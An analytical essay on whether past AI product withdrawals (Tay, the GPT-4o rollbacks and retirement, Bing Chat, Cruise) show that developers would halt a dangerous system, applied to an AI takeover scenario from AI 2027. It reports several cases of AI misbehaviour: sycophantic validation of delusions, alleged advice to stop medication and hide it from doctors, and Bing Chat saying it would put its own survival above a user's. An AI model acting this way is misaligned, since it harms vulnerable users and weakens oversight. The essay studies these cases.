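On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The press had already reported on users who developed delusions during long conversations with the chatbot, and GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. But OpenAI presented the change mostly as a simplification, with one system choosing between models automatically, so it is hard to say how far the removal was a safety measure.

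Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit about the new model quickly filled with complaints. Some subscribers canceled, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 10 August, three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return.

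OpenAI first restored GPT-4o for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Altman called the abrupt removal of older models "a mistake". Soon afterwards OpenAI made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users, but not to free users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again, according to VentureBeat.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected such resistance mainly from firms with products built on a model. Here it had the same effect but came from individuals, many of whom were attached to GPT-4o as a companion. Under pressure from users, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April and brought the model back in August, both times within days.

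OpenAI had decent reasons for restoring GPT-4o. Some users said they needed more time to move their work to another model, and losing a companion without warning can itself be harmful. One man told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But OpenAI also had reason to think the model was dangerous for some people. In a public question-and-answer session in late October, Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want" and promised that paying adults would keep access for the time being. That month, Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

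In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, saying that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in the linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to it. The memo, which came two months after the decision to restore GPT-4o, does not explain that decision, but it does show that OpenAI's managers saw a drawback to making the chatbot less agreeable.

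### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use. The announcement does not mention harm. However, To Vima reports that people briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that officials had said in internal meetings they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain.

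Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who have an interest in saying so, credited the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to act, but the company has not confirmed this. If they are right, OpenAI was responding partly to a legal threat, which makes the retirement weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than the April rollback.

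This time OpenAI did not give in to protests, although more than 20,000 people signed petitions. It had much less to lose than in August. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, while The Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 people on the $20 plan had all canceled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month. OpenAI was partly responsible for the low share, because only paying users could get GPT-4o and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. A company can gradually reduce its losses from withdrawing a popular model in this way, though it took OpenAI six months.

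Even then the withdrawal was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers with business, enterprise and education plans could use GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until 3 April 2026. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using it to build replacements for the companion they were losing.

The six months may have mattered greatly to some people who kept using GPT-4o. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who died on 12 February 2026, the day before the model's retirement. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and eventually stop her epilepsy medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking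 and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The case is newly filed, and a court would have to decide whether the model contributed to her death.

### Public harm and private warnings

In three successive decisions, OpenAI did what users seemed to want. It launched HH because people in the A/B tests liked it, withdrew it when people complained, and restored GPT-4o when subscribers protested. OpenAI went against the users who spoke up only when it retired GPT-4o, and by then they were few. The April rollback is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do if a system were both popular and dangerous, or if it ran only inside the company and had no users to complain.

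The rollback is evidence that OpenAI can act quickly once a failure is public and hard to deny. The launch is evidence of how it acts earlier, when a few specialists have a suspicion and the measurements look good. OpenBrain's choice in *AI 2027* is more like the launch. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI pledged to let such behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and in 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so its decision to launch in April 2025 may not reflect how it treats warnings now. But it did override its testers then, even though listening to them would only have delayed a minor update.

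## When AI products go wrong, how often do companies withdraw them?

People cite Tay, Gemini's images of people and the flattering GPT-4o update in debates about halting because the company halted in each case. Statisticians call this way of choosing cases "selection on the outcome." A list chosen this way can show that companies sometimes withdraw faulty products, but not how often. A list of ten reversals would look the same whether companies had reversed after 10 of 12 failures or 10 of 1,000. To work out the rate, researchers have to start with failures, including those after which the company changed nothing, and count how many led to withdrawals.

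There is no reliable estimate of the rate of withdrawal. But a few research groups have counted how organizations responded to recorded AI incidents, and based on their counts, lasting withdrawals appear to be uncommon.

### Counts from the incident databases

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving a withdrawal rate. It covers all 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers compile largely from news reports. The researchers studied 200 incidents closely to draw up a list of ten kinds of response, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to label which of these had followed each incident.

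In 47 incidents (4.4%), someone discontinued a product, feature or dataset permanently or for a long time. Companies did so in 39 of these, including the one involving Tay. Smaller steps were more common. In 121 incidents someone removed content or recalled a product, and in 112 the system's design changed. The usual response was a public statement, made after 541 incidents, which could be an apology, an excuse or a denial.

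Between 121 and 168 incidents, or 11% to 16%, led to a discontinuation, a removal or a recall. The figure is a range because one incident can fall into several categories. It probably overstates how often companies withdrew a system, because it includes steps taken by regulators and users, as well as cases where a company deleted some harmful content but left the system running.

The model's coding adds some uncertainty. On a sample that people had also coded, it classified about 87% of the actions correctly. That is accurate enough for common responses, but the errors could distort the count of a rare one such as discontinuation. If the model had wrongly reported a discontinuation in 1% of the roughly 1,000 incidents without one, about ten of the 47 it reported would be false. It may also have missed some real discontinuations.

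Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reached a similar figure by hand. By October 2025 the AIAAIC Repository had grown to 2,109 entries. They searched its notes on how organizations had responded for words such as "suspension", "pause" and "withdrawal", and found 143 cases. They read these and dropped 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the organization had not abandoned it. The remaining 91 cases make up 4.3% of the repository. The agreement with Xiao and colleagues is only mildly reassuring, since both groups used the same repository.

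Both studies use strict criteria for what counts as abandoning a system. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that an organization had only updated or later brought back. Under that rule, Gemini's images of people and the GPT-4o rollback would probably not count, leaving only Tay among the three famous cases. Companies could therefore pause products quite often even if they rarely abandon them.

The share also depends on which incidents one includes. In many of them, no company could have withdrawn anything. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in a different collection, the AI Incident Database, and found that in 9.4% of them nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system. Most of these involved deepfakes. In other incidents, a withdrawal would have been an overreaction. If only a quarter of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues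 studied called for one, and all 47 discontinuations were among these 265, the rate would be 18%. The quarter is invented, because nobody has sorted the incidents this way, but it shows that 4% could be far too low as a measure of companies' willingness to withdraw a product when they should.

### What the databases leave out

Most reports in the incident databases come from people outside the companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the filings that US-listed companies must make to the securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. In half of the matched incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident.

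Incident databases contain very few failures from before release. MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database classes only 2% of reported incidents as pre-deployment. The databases miss cases where a developer cancels a dangerous model in testing and tells nobody, as well as cases where it ignores the same test results and nothing leaks. It is hard to say which happens more often, and these are the decisions that matter most for a company like OpenBrain.

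Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who work on AI systems about such decisions. The 28 practitioners who qualified described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned, many of them before deployment, and five that the organization had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17 cases, and technical difficulties in 14. Among the public cases, by contrast, ethical concerns contributed to 81 of 91 abandonments. The survey is tiny and its respondents volunteered, but it suggests that many quiet cancellations have little to do with danger and should not all be counted as restraint.

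Even in public cases, the stated reason may not be the real one. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

Official explanations from companies are rarer still. The AI Incident Database's editors tag reports that contain a response, which *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes as an official public response from an organization allegedly responsible. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for 48 of the 962 incidents, but only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others recorded statements by victims, legislators or other people, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. The editors began tagging only in 2023, so they have surely missed some older statements.

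The five include Microsoft's apology for Tay and Google's statement about Gemini. Both companies publicly admitted a specific failure, which is unusual even apart from the halt. Their cases are easy to reconstruct and cite partly because of these admissions.

Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies respond more often when they are plainly responsible. The same organization had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response.

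### Which systems organizations abandon

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms and found that organizations had abandoned 24 of them, or 60%. This is about 14 times the share that Chappidi and Singh found, largely because the researchers chose their cases differently. Johnson and colleagues included only systems that someone had campaigned against or an organization had already dropped, and picked 40 that covered many fields and had left enough documents to study. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had stopped using it. They do not present the 60% as a rate. A report that Carnegie UK (2022) published with the Data Justice Lab is more selective still, examining only automated systems that governments had canceled, 61 in all.

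Researchers can still use samples like these to learn what makes abandonment easier. Johnson and colleagues found that organizations could drop stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than systems that other work depended on. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, would receive. Ending its use took three years and a court ruling, and officials then had to quickly find another way to allocate care. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had installed a sepsis prediction model in several hundred American hospitals. When independent researchers found serious flaws, Epic rebuilt the model and kept the product.

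Publicity also helped bring about withdrawals. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Oregon's welfare department had used a tool for predicting child abuse for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and it decided to stop two weeks later. Most organizations that abandoned a system did so voluntarily, which supports the second premise of the argument from reversals, although many were under heavy criticism when they decided. Abandonments that came through the courts took years.

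Some abandoned systems stayed on sale elsewhere. The police in Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, but its maker kept selling it to other cities. A month later the company renamed itself Geolitica.

By these criteria, a model like Agent-4, which does its developer's own research out of public view, would be especially hard to stop.

### Ten further cases

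The table below adds ten cases, some of which ended in a repair or restriction rather than a withdrawal. The organizations seldom published their losses, so the cost entries are rough judgments based on what they stopped.

| Case | Warning | Who raised it | Response | Duration | Cost of halting | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving tests, 2018 | Frequent minor accidents, then a pedestrian's death | A manager beforehand; the police afterwards | Stopped all tests on public roads | Nine months | High: research time and ground lost to rivals | Arizona banned the tests eight days later |
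| Amazon Rekognition, 2020 | More errors on women and people with darker skin | Academics and civil liberties groups | Stopped police use of its face recognition | One year, then indefinite | Probably low | Mass protests against police violence |
| Epic's sepsis model, from 2021 | Poor predictions | Independent researchers | Rebuilt the model | No halt | None from halting; some for the redesign | Critical research and press |
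| Meta's Galactica, 2022 | Fluent but false scientific text | Scientists trying the demo | Withdrew the demo | Permanent | Very low: a free demo, three days old | Online criticism |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Threats and declarations of love | Users and journalists | Limited the length of chats | Eased after four days | Low: less use of a preview | Press |
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, 2023 | Dieting advice | Activists and users on Instagram | Denied the problem, then withdrew Tessa | Permanent | Low in money, but human helpline staff had gone | Viral posts |
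| Cruise's robotaxis, 2023 | A car dragged an injured pedestrian | California's regulators | Carried on for three weeks, then stopped driverless service everywhere | Driverless service never resumed | Very high | California suspended its permits first |
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Poorly protected screenshots of all a user did | Security researchers | Postponed and redesigned the feature | About ten months | Moderate: new PCs lacked their main selling point | Questions from the UK's privacy regulator |
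| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Users and Jewish groups | Deleted posts and briefly stopped text replies | Days | Low | Press; a court order in Turkey |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | Images undressing real people | Victims, users and journalists | Restricted the image tool | Lasting restriction, no full halt | Low to moderate | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia; a UK investigation |

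Meta and the charity behind Tessa each permanently withdrew a whole product, a stand-alone chatbot or demo that earned no money. Microsoft and xAI (the maker of Grok) kept their main chatbots running and restricted or repaired them. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, in July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts. Uber's and Cruise's halts were the most expensive. Each came after a car had killed or badly injured someone, and a state government was involved in both.

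This fits the idea that companies halt readily when they have little to lose by it, but it is weak evidence. The ten cases were hand-picked, and someone who suspected the opposite pattern could surely find ten others. Well-documented cases are also the ones that attracted journalists or regulators, so outside pressure will look more important in the table than it is. The cases also differ in how easily the company could fix the product, not just in how much it stood to lose. Meta, for example, had no quick way to make Galactica truthful, whereas Microsoft could encrypt Recall's screenshots.

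### When stopping was expensive

Uber's case best supports the argument that past reversals show AI developers will halt. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately suspended testing in every city, more than a week before Arizona's governor banned it from testing there. The company spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars and other advanced projects, but for most of that year it gained no experience from self-driving tests on public roads. Its rival Waymo launched a paid robotaxi service in December, the same month Uber cautiously resumed testing in Pittsburgh.

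Uber therefore gave up research time and gave a competitor an advantage without waiting for an order to stop, though it could probably have expected one. But it stopped only after someone had died. The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the cars were regularly having accidents and that the backup drivers were poorly trained, and he suggested a much smaller fleet. Uber did not halt its tests in those five days, though it may just have needed more time to consider a long email. The case still resembles OpenAI's launch of HH, because in both cases the work continued despite an insider's warning and stopped soon after a public failure.

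Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reacted more slowly. On 2 October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise kept its driverless service running. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had not told it about the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, which went further than California could require. By then it had lost its most important market and much of the public's trust, so continuing elsewhere had become less attractive. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than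 $10 billion on it.

Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition is harder to classify. Johnson and colleagues say that Gender Shades, an audit of how accurately commercial face recognition worked for different races and sexes, influenced many such moratoriums. Amazon had disputed similar findings about Rekognition in 2019 and continued to sell it to the police. It stopped in June 2020, about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd and two days after IBM left the face recognition business. Amazon gave up a whole class of customers and extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021, so it deserves more credit than a company that pauses for a week. But the police were probably a very small part of a cloud business with sales of about $45 billion in 2020, so giving up even such important customers probably cost Amazon little.

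### Tay and Bing Chat

Tay and Bing Chat are a closer comparison, since Microsoft ran both and users provoked both into saying alarming things within days. Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which used an OpenAI model, as part of its search engine on 7 February 2023, and more than a million people joined the public waiting list in two days. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, insisted that the year was still 2022, or told a student that it would put its own survival above his. On 16 February The New York Times published a long exchange in which the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

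Microsoft kept Bing Chat running with new limits, whereas it had suspended Tay. On 15 February it said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and two days later it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. This worked fairly well, because most of the strange replies had come late in long conversations. On 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, and it raised them further over the following months. In May it opened Bing Chat to everyone.

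Microsoft had far more to lose with Bing Chat than with Tay. On launch day it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Google dominated that market and had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. If Microsoft had taken Bing Chat offline for as long as it took to replace Tay, it would have given up its best chance in years to win users from Google.

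In its 2016 apology for its chatbot Tay, Microsoft wrote that it had done extensive user studies and stress tests before the launch. It also argued that developers have to improve AI by trying it out with many people, "often in public forums", and it said much the same about Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft took Tay offline despite this belief, so the belief cannot by itself explain why the company left Bing Chat running.

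A sensible company might have treated Tay and Bing Chat differently even if they had been equally valuable. Tay posted its insults publicly, so they could offend people who had never spoken to it, whereas Bing Chat mostly disturbed its own users, many of whom were trying to provoke it. Microsoft also had a quick partial fix for Bing Chat but no obvious way to protect Tay from a hostile crowd. Microsoft's response to Tay was a poor predictor of its response to a strategic product, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to cost.

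Microsoft's decision to launch is more telling than its later response, because before the launch it could not yet limit the damage by shortening conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged Microsoft to add the model to Bing more slowly and had warned that the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Following that advice would have delayed Microsoft's challenge to Google, and Microsoft launched anyway.

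## How much does a cheap reversal tell us about a costly one?

Microsoft took Tay offline within a day but kept Bing Chat running, and one plausible reason is that it had far more to lose by shutting down Bing Chat. To judge how much we can learn about an expensive halt from a cheap one, it helps to write down a rule for how a developer decides whether to halt. Any such rule is a simplification, since companies don't add up their motives in dollars and the people who decide often disagree, but it makes it easier to see which motives a particular halt is evidence for.

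### A rule for when a developer halts

Suppose a developer's faulty system might do $10 billion of harm (H), and the chance of that harm is 10% if the developer carries on and 4% if it halts. The developer's own halt then lowers the chance of harm by 0.06 (Δp), which prevents $600 million of harm on average. These numbers, like the others used with the rule, are invented.

Most of the harm would fall on other people. A company may still count some of it as its own, because it expects to pay damages or because its managers care about the victims. Let s be the share it counts, from 0 if it ignores the harm to 1 if it treats a stranger's loss like its own. If s is 0.05, preventing the harm is worth $30 million to this developer.

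Carrying on in full view of the public also has a reputational price, R, which includes bad headlines, lost customers and angry politicians. A company can pay this price even for a fault that does little damage. On the other side is C, the cost of halting. The developer halts when

Δp·s·H + R > C

If R is $20 million, the left side comes to $50 million, so the developer halts if halting costs $40 million but not if it costs $60 million. All five terms represent what the decision-makers believe, so someone who hasn't noticed a danger will act as if Δp were zero, however large it really is.

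Outsiders can see whether a company halted and can sometimes estimate R and C, but they can't see how much weight it gave to preventing harm. Moving R to the other side shows what they can infer from a halt:

Δp·s·H > C − R

If halting a product cost a company $1 billion more than the reputational damage it avoided, the decision to halt shows that the company valued preventing the harm at more than $1 billion. But if the halt cost less than the reputational damage it avoided, even a company that cared nothing about the harm would have halted.

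### What the famous reversals reveal

For Tay, C was near zero, because the chatbot earned nothing and nobody depended on it. R was large and growing with every tweet. If R was $10 million and C was $100,000, the shutdown shows only that Microsoft valued preventing harm at more than minus $9.9 million, which is true of any company. A company that didn't care about harm would also have shut Tay down, so the shutdown isn't evidence of whether Microsoft cared, though it may well have cared a great deal and its apology may have been sincere.

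The same is roughly true of Google's pause. Google gave up part of a free feature and could expect trouble in Congress if it didn't pause. OpenAI gave up little when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, because it had a fallback version that users preferred. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, R changed sign, because the withdrawal angered subscribers and halting hurt OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI brought the model back within days.

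OpenAI's two decisions about the April update come close to testing how much R matters. C was small both times, but R was near zero before the launch, when only insiders knew of the testers' doubts, and large a few days later. OpenAI launched the update and then withdrew it, which is what we would expect if it responds to embarrassment. But by the time it withdrew the update, it also had better evidence and probably believed the update could do more harm than it had thought, so we can't attribute the whole change to its reputation.

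### The rule applied to a takeover

In a fast takeover, there may be no outside pressure to halt because outsiders can't see what is happening, as with Agent-4 in *AI 2027* before the leak. OpenBrain also has a strong reason not to halt, since it could lose its lead. If companies reversed in the past only because outside pressure outweighed what they would lose by reversing, their record gives no reason to expect a halt here.

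But H is also different, because a takeover could kill the people who make the decision, and their families. An executive can't treat that as somebody else's problem, as they can with the harm from a faulty chatbot. Even if s is a tiny fraction of the total harm, s·H is very large. This is the best reason to think that self-interest will be enough to make developers halt.

The decision then depends mostly on Δp. Rearranging the rule gives the smallest Δp at which a developer will halt:

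Δp > (C − R) / (s·H)

Suppose that R is zero, halting costs $50 billion, and the leadership would give up $1 trillion to avoid a takeover that was otherwise certain. The threshold is then 0.05, or 5 percentage points. An executive who thinks halting lowers the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points will halt, while one who thinks it lowers the chance by one point will carry on, even if both are equally afraid of dying.

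The executive may estimate a low Δp because they think the warning signs are false alarms, or that it is already too late for a halt to help. Someone who takes the danger very seriously may also estimate a low Δp if they think a rival will build the same kind of system anyway. If the chance of takeover is 20% when OpenBrain continues and 18% when it halts, Δp is only 0.02, and OpenBrain continues despite the 20% chance of catastrophe.

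If the leadership thinks the rival is more reckless, it may believe that halting would raise the chance of takeover, say from 20% to 25%. Δp is then −0.05, and a larger H strengthens the case for continuing. The claim that a company will surely stop when lives are at stake therefore depends on the company believing that stopping will save them. The old cases hardly tested this. For example, when Microsoft took Tay offline, Tay's tweets stopped, and no rival was going to post them instead.

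Beliefs about Δp may also depend on C. People who would lose a lot by halting have a motive to find the evidence of danger weak or to think that a rival would catch up immediately. They may believe this sincerely, especially when the evidence is as ambiguous as OpenBrain's.

### Cautious and image-driven developers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much one should learn from a reversal. Suppose every developer is either cautious, giving a lot of weight to preventing harm, or image-driven, halting mainly when carrying on would look bad. Some critics see real companies as image-driven. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

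Say that the chance that a given developer is cautious is 30% before any evidence. When a product fails publicly and withdrawing it is cheap, a cautious developer does so with probability 0.95 and an image-driven one with probability 0.90. After one such rollback, the chance that the developer is cautious is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The rollback raises the chance that the developer is cautious from 30% to about 31%. Suppose instead that the developer halts when halting is expensive, which a cautious developer does with probability 0.5 and an image-driven one with probability 0.1. The same calculation then gives 0.15 / 0.22, or about 68%. The table adds other outcomes, and its last column shows the chance that the developer will halt the next time halting is expensive. All the numbers are invented.

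| What the developer did | Probability if cautious | Probability if image-driven | Chance that it is cautious | Chance of a costly halt next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% | 22.0% |
| One cheap rollback | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31.1% | 22.5% |
| Three cheap rollbacks | 0.86 | 0.73 | 33.5% | 23.4% |
| Refused a cheap rollback | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| One costly halt | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68.2% | 37.3% |
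| Refused a costly halt | 0.50 | 0.90 | 19.2% | 17.7% |

With these numbers, about 30 cheap rollbacks by one company would provide as much evidence of caution as a single costly halt. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly may be an example of a costlier halt. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity capabilities too advanced for a broad release.

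The result for three rollbacks applies only if the same company made all three. The famous reversals came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, one each, so the chance that any one of these companies is cautious rises to about 31%. If frontier developers are all of the same type, perhaps because they have similar investors and compete for the same customers, the three rollbacks can be counted together, but the chance still rises only to 33.5%. Also, once a company has a routine for rolling back products, its second and third rollbacks are weaker evidence than its first, but the calculation treats each one as a new test.

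If the chance that an image-driven developer would roll back a product were 0.6 rather than 0.90, the famous cases would be better evidence, and one rollback would raise the chance of caution to about 40%. For Tay, 0.6 is hard to believe, because it would mean that four in ten image-conscious companies would have left a chatbot online while it denied the Holocaust. It is more plausible for OpenAI's rollback of o4-mini in June 2025, which followed automated content flags rather than a public outcry. An image-driven company would have had less reason to act, so this little-known reversal may be better evidence of caution than the famous one two months earlier.

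### Why a signal has to be costly

In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals a commitment because an actor without that commitment would find it too expensive. The classic model, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), deals with employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to employers and the other is worth 2. Education doesn't have to make anyone more productive, but a level y of it costs the more productive workers y/2 and the others y.

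Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will forgo education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education. If y* is 1.5, for example, a less productive worker who paid for the education would keep 0.5 and a more productive worker would keep 1.25, compared with the 1 either would earn without it.

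If the employer sets the education requirement at only 0.5, the less productive workers get the education too, because they still keep 1.5. Everyone then has the diploma, so the employer can't use it to tell workers apart. Tay's shutdown is like this diploma, because it sacrificed so little that both types of developer would have been willing to shut it down.

Spence emphasizes that a signal has to cost the better type less, since a high cost that is the same for everyone doesn't separate the types. A halt can have a lower net cost for a cautious company than for an image-driven one, even if both lose the same revenue, because the cautious company values preventing the harm more. If halting costs each company $1 billion, and preventing the harm is worth $1.2 billion to the cautious company and $100 million to the other, only the cautious company comes out ahead.

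Other differences between companies can also mislead an observer. A developer that is six months ahead gives up less by pausing for a month than one that is two weeks ahead. A company whose new model is disappointing or too expensive to run loses little by canceling its release. In both cases, the halt could look like caution when it mainly reflects the company's competitive position. Using a halt as evidence therefore requires knowing how much the company gave up by halting at that time.

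Reputation can partly replace costly signals. Spence's job applicants are rarely in the market, so they have no reputation to protect, whereas frontier developers make public claims every month and can lose their credibility. Their promises therefore carry some weight even when making them requires no sacrifice. But a company protects its reputation for the sake of later dealings, and executives who think the next few months will decide who controls the most powerful technology in history may not worry much about later dealings.

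A 2023 brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI but defined them somewhat differently, as statements and actions for which the sender loses something if it later backs down. One of the brief's four mechanisms is "tying hands," in which a company or government makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. In the other three, the sender pays at the start (sunk costs), pays later (installment costs), or pays at the start but may recover the money (reducible costs).

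Under the decision rule, tying hands raises R in advance. A developer that has publicly promised to halt under certain conditions will look worse if it carries on, so even one driven by its image becomes more likely to stop. The halt then reveals less about how much the company cares, but this hardly matters to anyone who just wants the system stopped. The promise must be specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company breaks it. Outsiders would have found it very hard to tell if Microsoft had broken its promise to bring Tay back only when it was "confident".

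### Do people act on their convictions when it is expensive?

Even a developer known to be cautious might not stay cautious if the cost were high enough. Sociologists have studied a similar problem in individuals' environmental behavior for decades. According to the low-cost hypothesis, people act on environmental concern mainly when doing so is cheap and convenient. Diekmann and Preisendörfer tested this in *Green and Greenback* (2003) on a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany and found support for it. According to *Distinguishing between Low- and High-Cost Pro-Environmental Behavior* (Rau, Nicolai and colleagues, 2024), the 2003 study treated recycling and shopping as low-cost behavior and transport as high-cost behavior. So environmental concern is more useful for predicting whether people sort their rubbish than whether they give up driving.

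People can exaggerate their good deeds in surveys, but experiments with real money have found something similar. In one, Americans received a sum that they could keep or put towards preventing carbon dioxide emissions, at a substantial risk of losing it. Linnaeus University reports that they generally invested when the stakes were low but not when they were high. *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo, 2019) found that environmental attitudes affected behavior only in the low-cost situations. The paper's interpretation is that concerned people take cheap steps to reduce the discomfort of not living up to their beliefs, and avoid expensive steps that would do more good. If companies were similar, they could make many cheap reversals over the years and still be reluctant to make costly ones.

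A larger experiment also varied how much good the participants could do. In Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022), *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, 1,536 people each chose 25 times between a bonus that would cause a stated amount of carbon dioxide emissions and no bonus with no emissions. The emissions were real, because the researchers bought and retired European emission permits depending on what people chose. Pro-environmental attitudes predicted behavior at every bonus level, but much less strongly as the bonus rose from 20 cents to a dollar, and more strongly as the emissions rose.

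In terms of the decision rule, people's convictions mattered less as C increased and more as H increased. In a takeover, both are enormous. Most participants could gain at most a dollar, and a study of such small sums can't show which effect would be stronger when a company has to choose between keeping its lead and avoiding a possible catastrophe.

The evidence on recycling is also mixed. In *Effort as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, Schultz and Oskamp (1996) reviewed earlier research and found that environmental concern was usually more closely related to recycling where people had to carry their waste to a collection point than where recycling took less effort. In their own experiment, concerned students recycled more in a setting that demanded a lot of effort. In *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, Best and Kneip (2011) studied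 households before and after curbside collection began. Concern mattered when people had to take their recycling somewhere, but made no difference once recycling was easy. These results are the opposite of what the low-cost hypothesis predicts.

Keuschnigg and Kratz (2018), in *Thou Shalt Recycle*, think social pressure explains the disagreement. They surveyed 754 households in Munich, where residents take glass and plastics to neighborhood containers, and used the walking distance to the nearest container to measure the effort required. About 82% said they always recycled glass, which their neighbors expected, but only 48% said they always recycled plastics, for which the social norm was weaker. For plastics, concerned households recycled noticeably more than unconcerned ones when the container was close, and the difference shrank with distance, as the low-cost hypothesis predicts. For glass,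 the two groups behaved almost identically when the container was close and differed clearly only beyond about 200 meters.

The glass results closely parallel Tay. When others expect an action and it takes little effort, nearly everyone does it, so doing it doesn't show who cares. Keuschnigg and Kratz quote earlier researchers who described such behavior as "so easy to do that everyone's attitude is strong enough". The study also has a counterpart to R vanishing. People in larger apartment buildings, where it is harder to trace a bottle in the shared bin to a household, were less likely to recycle glass. Doubling the number of tenants went with a fall of about three percentage points. There was no such pattern for plastics.

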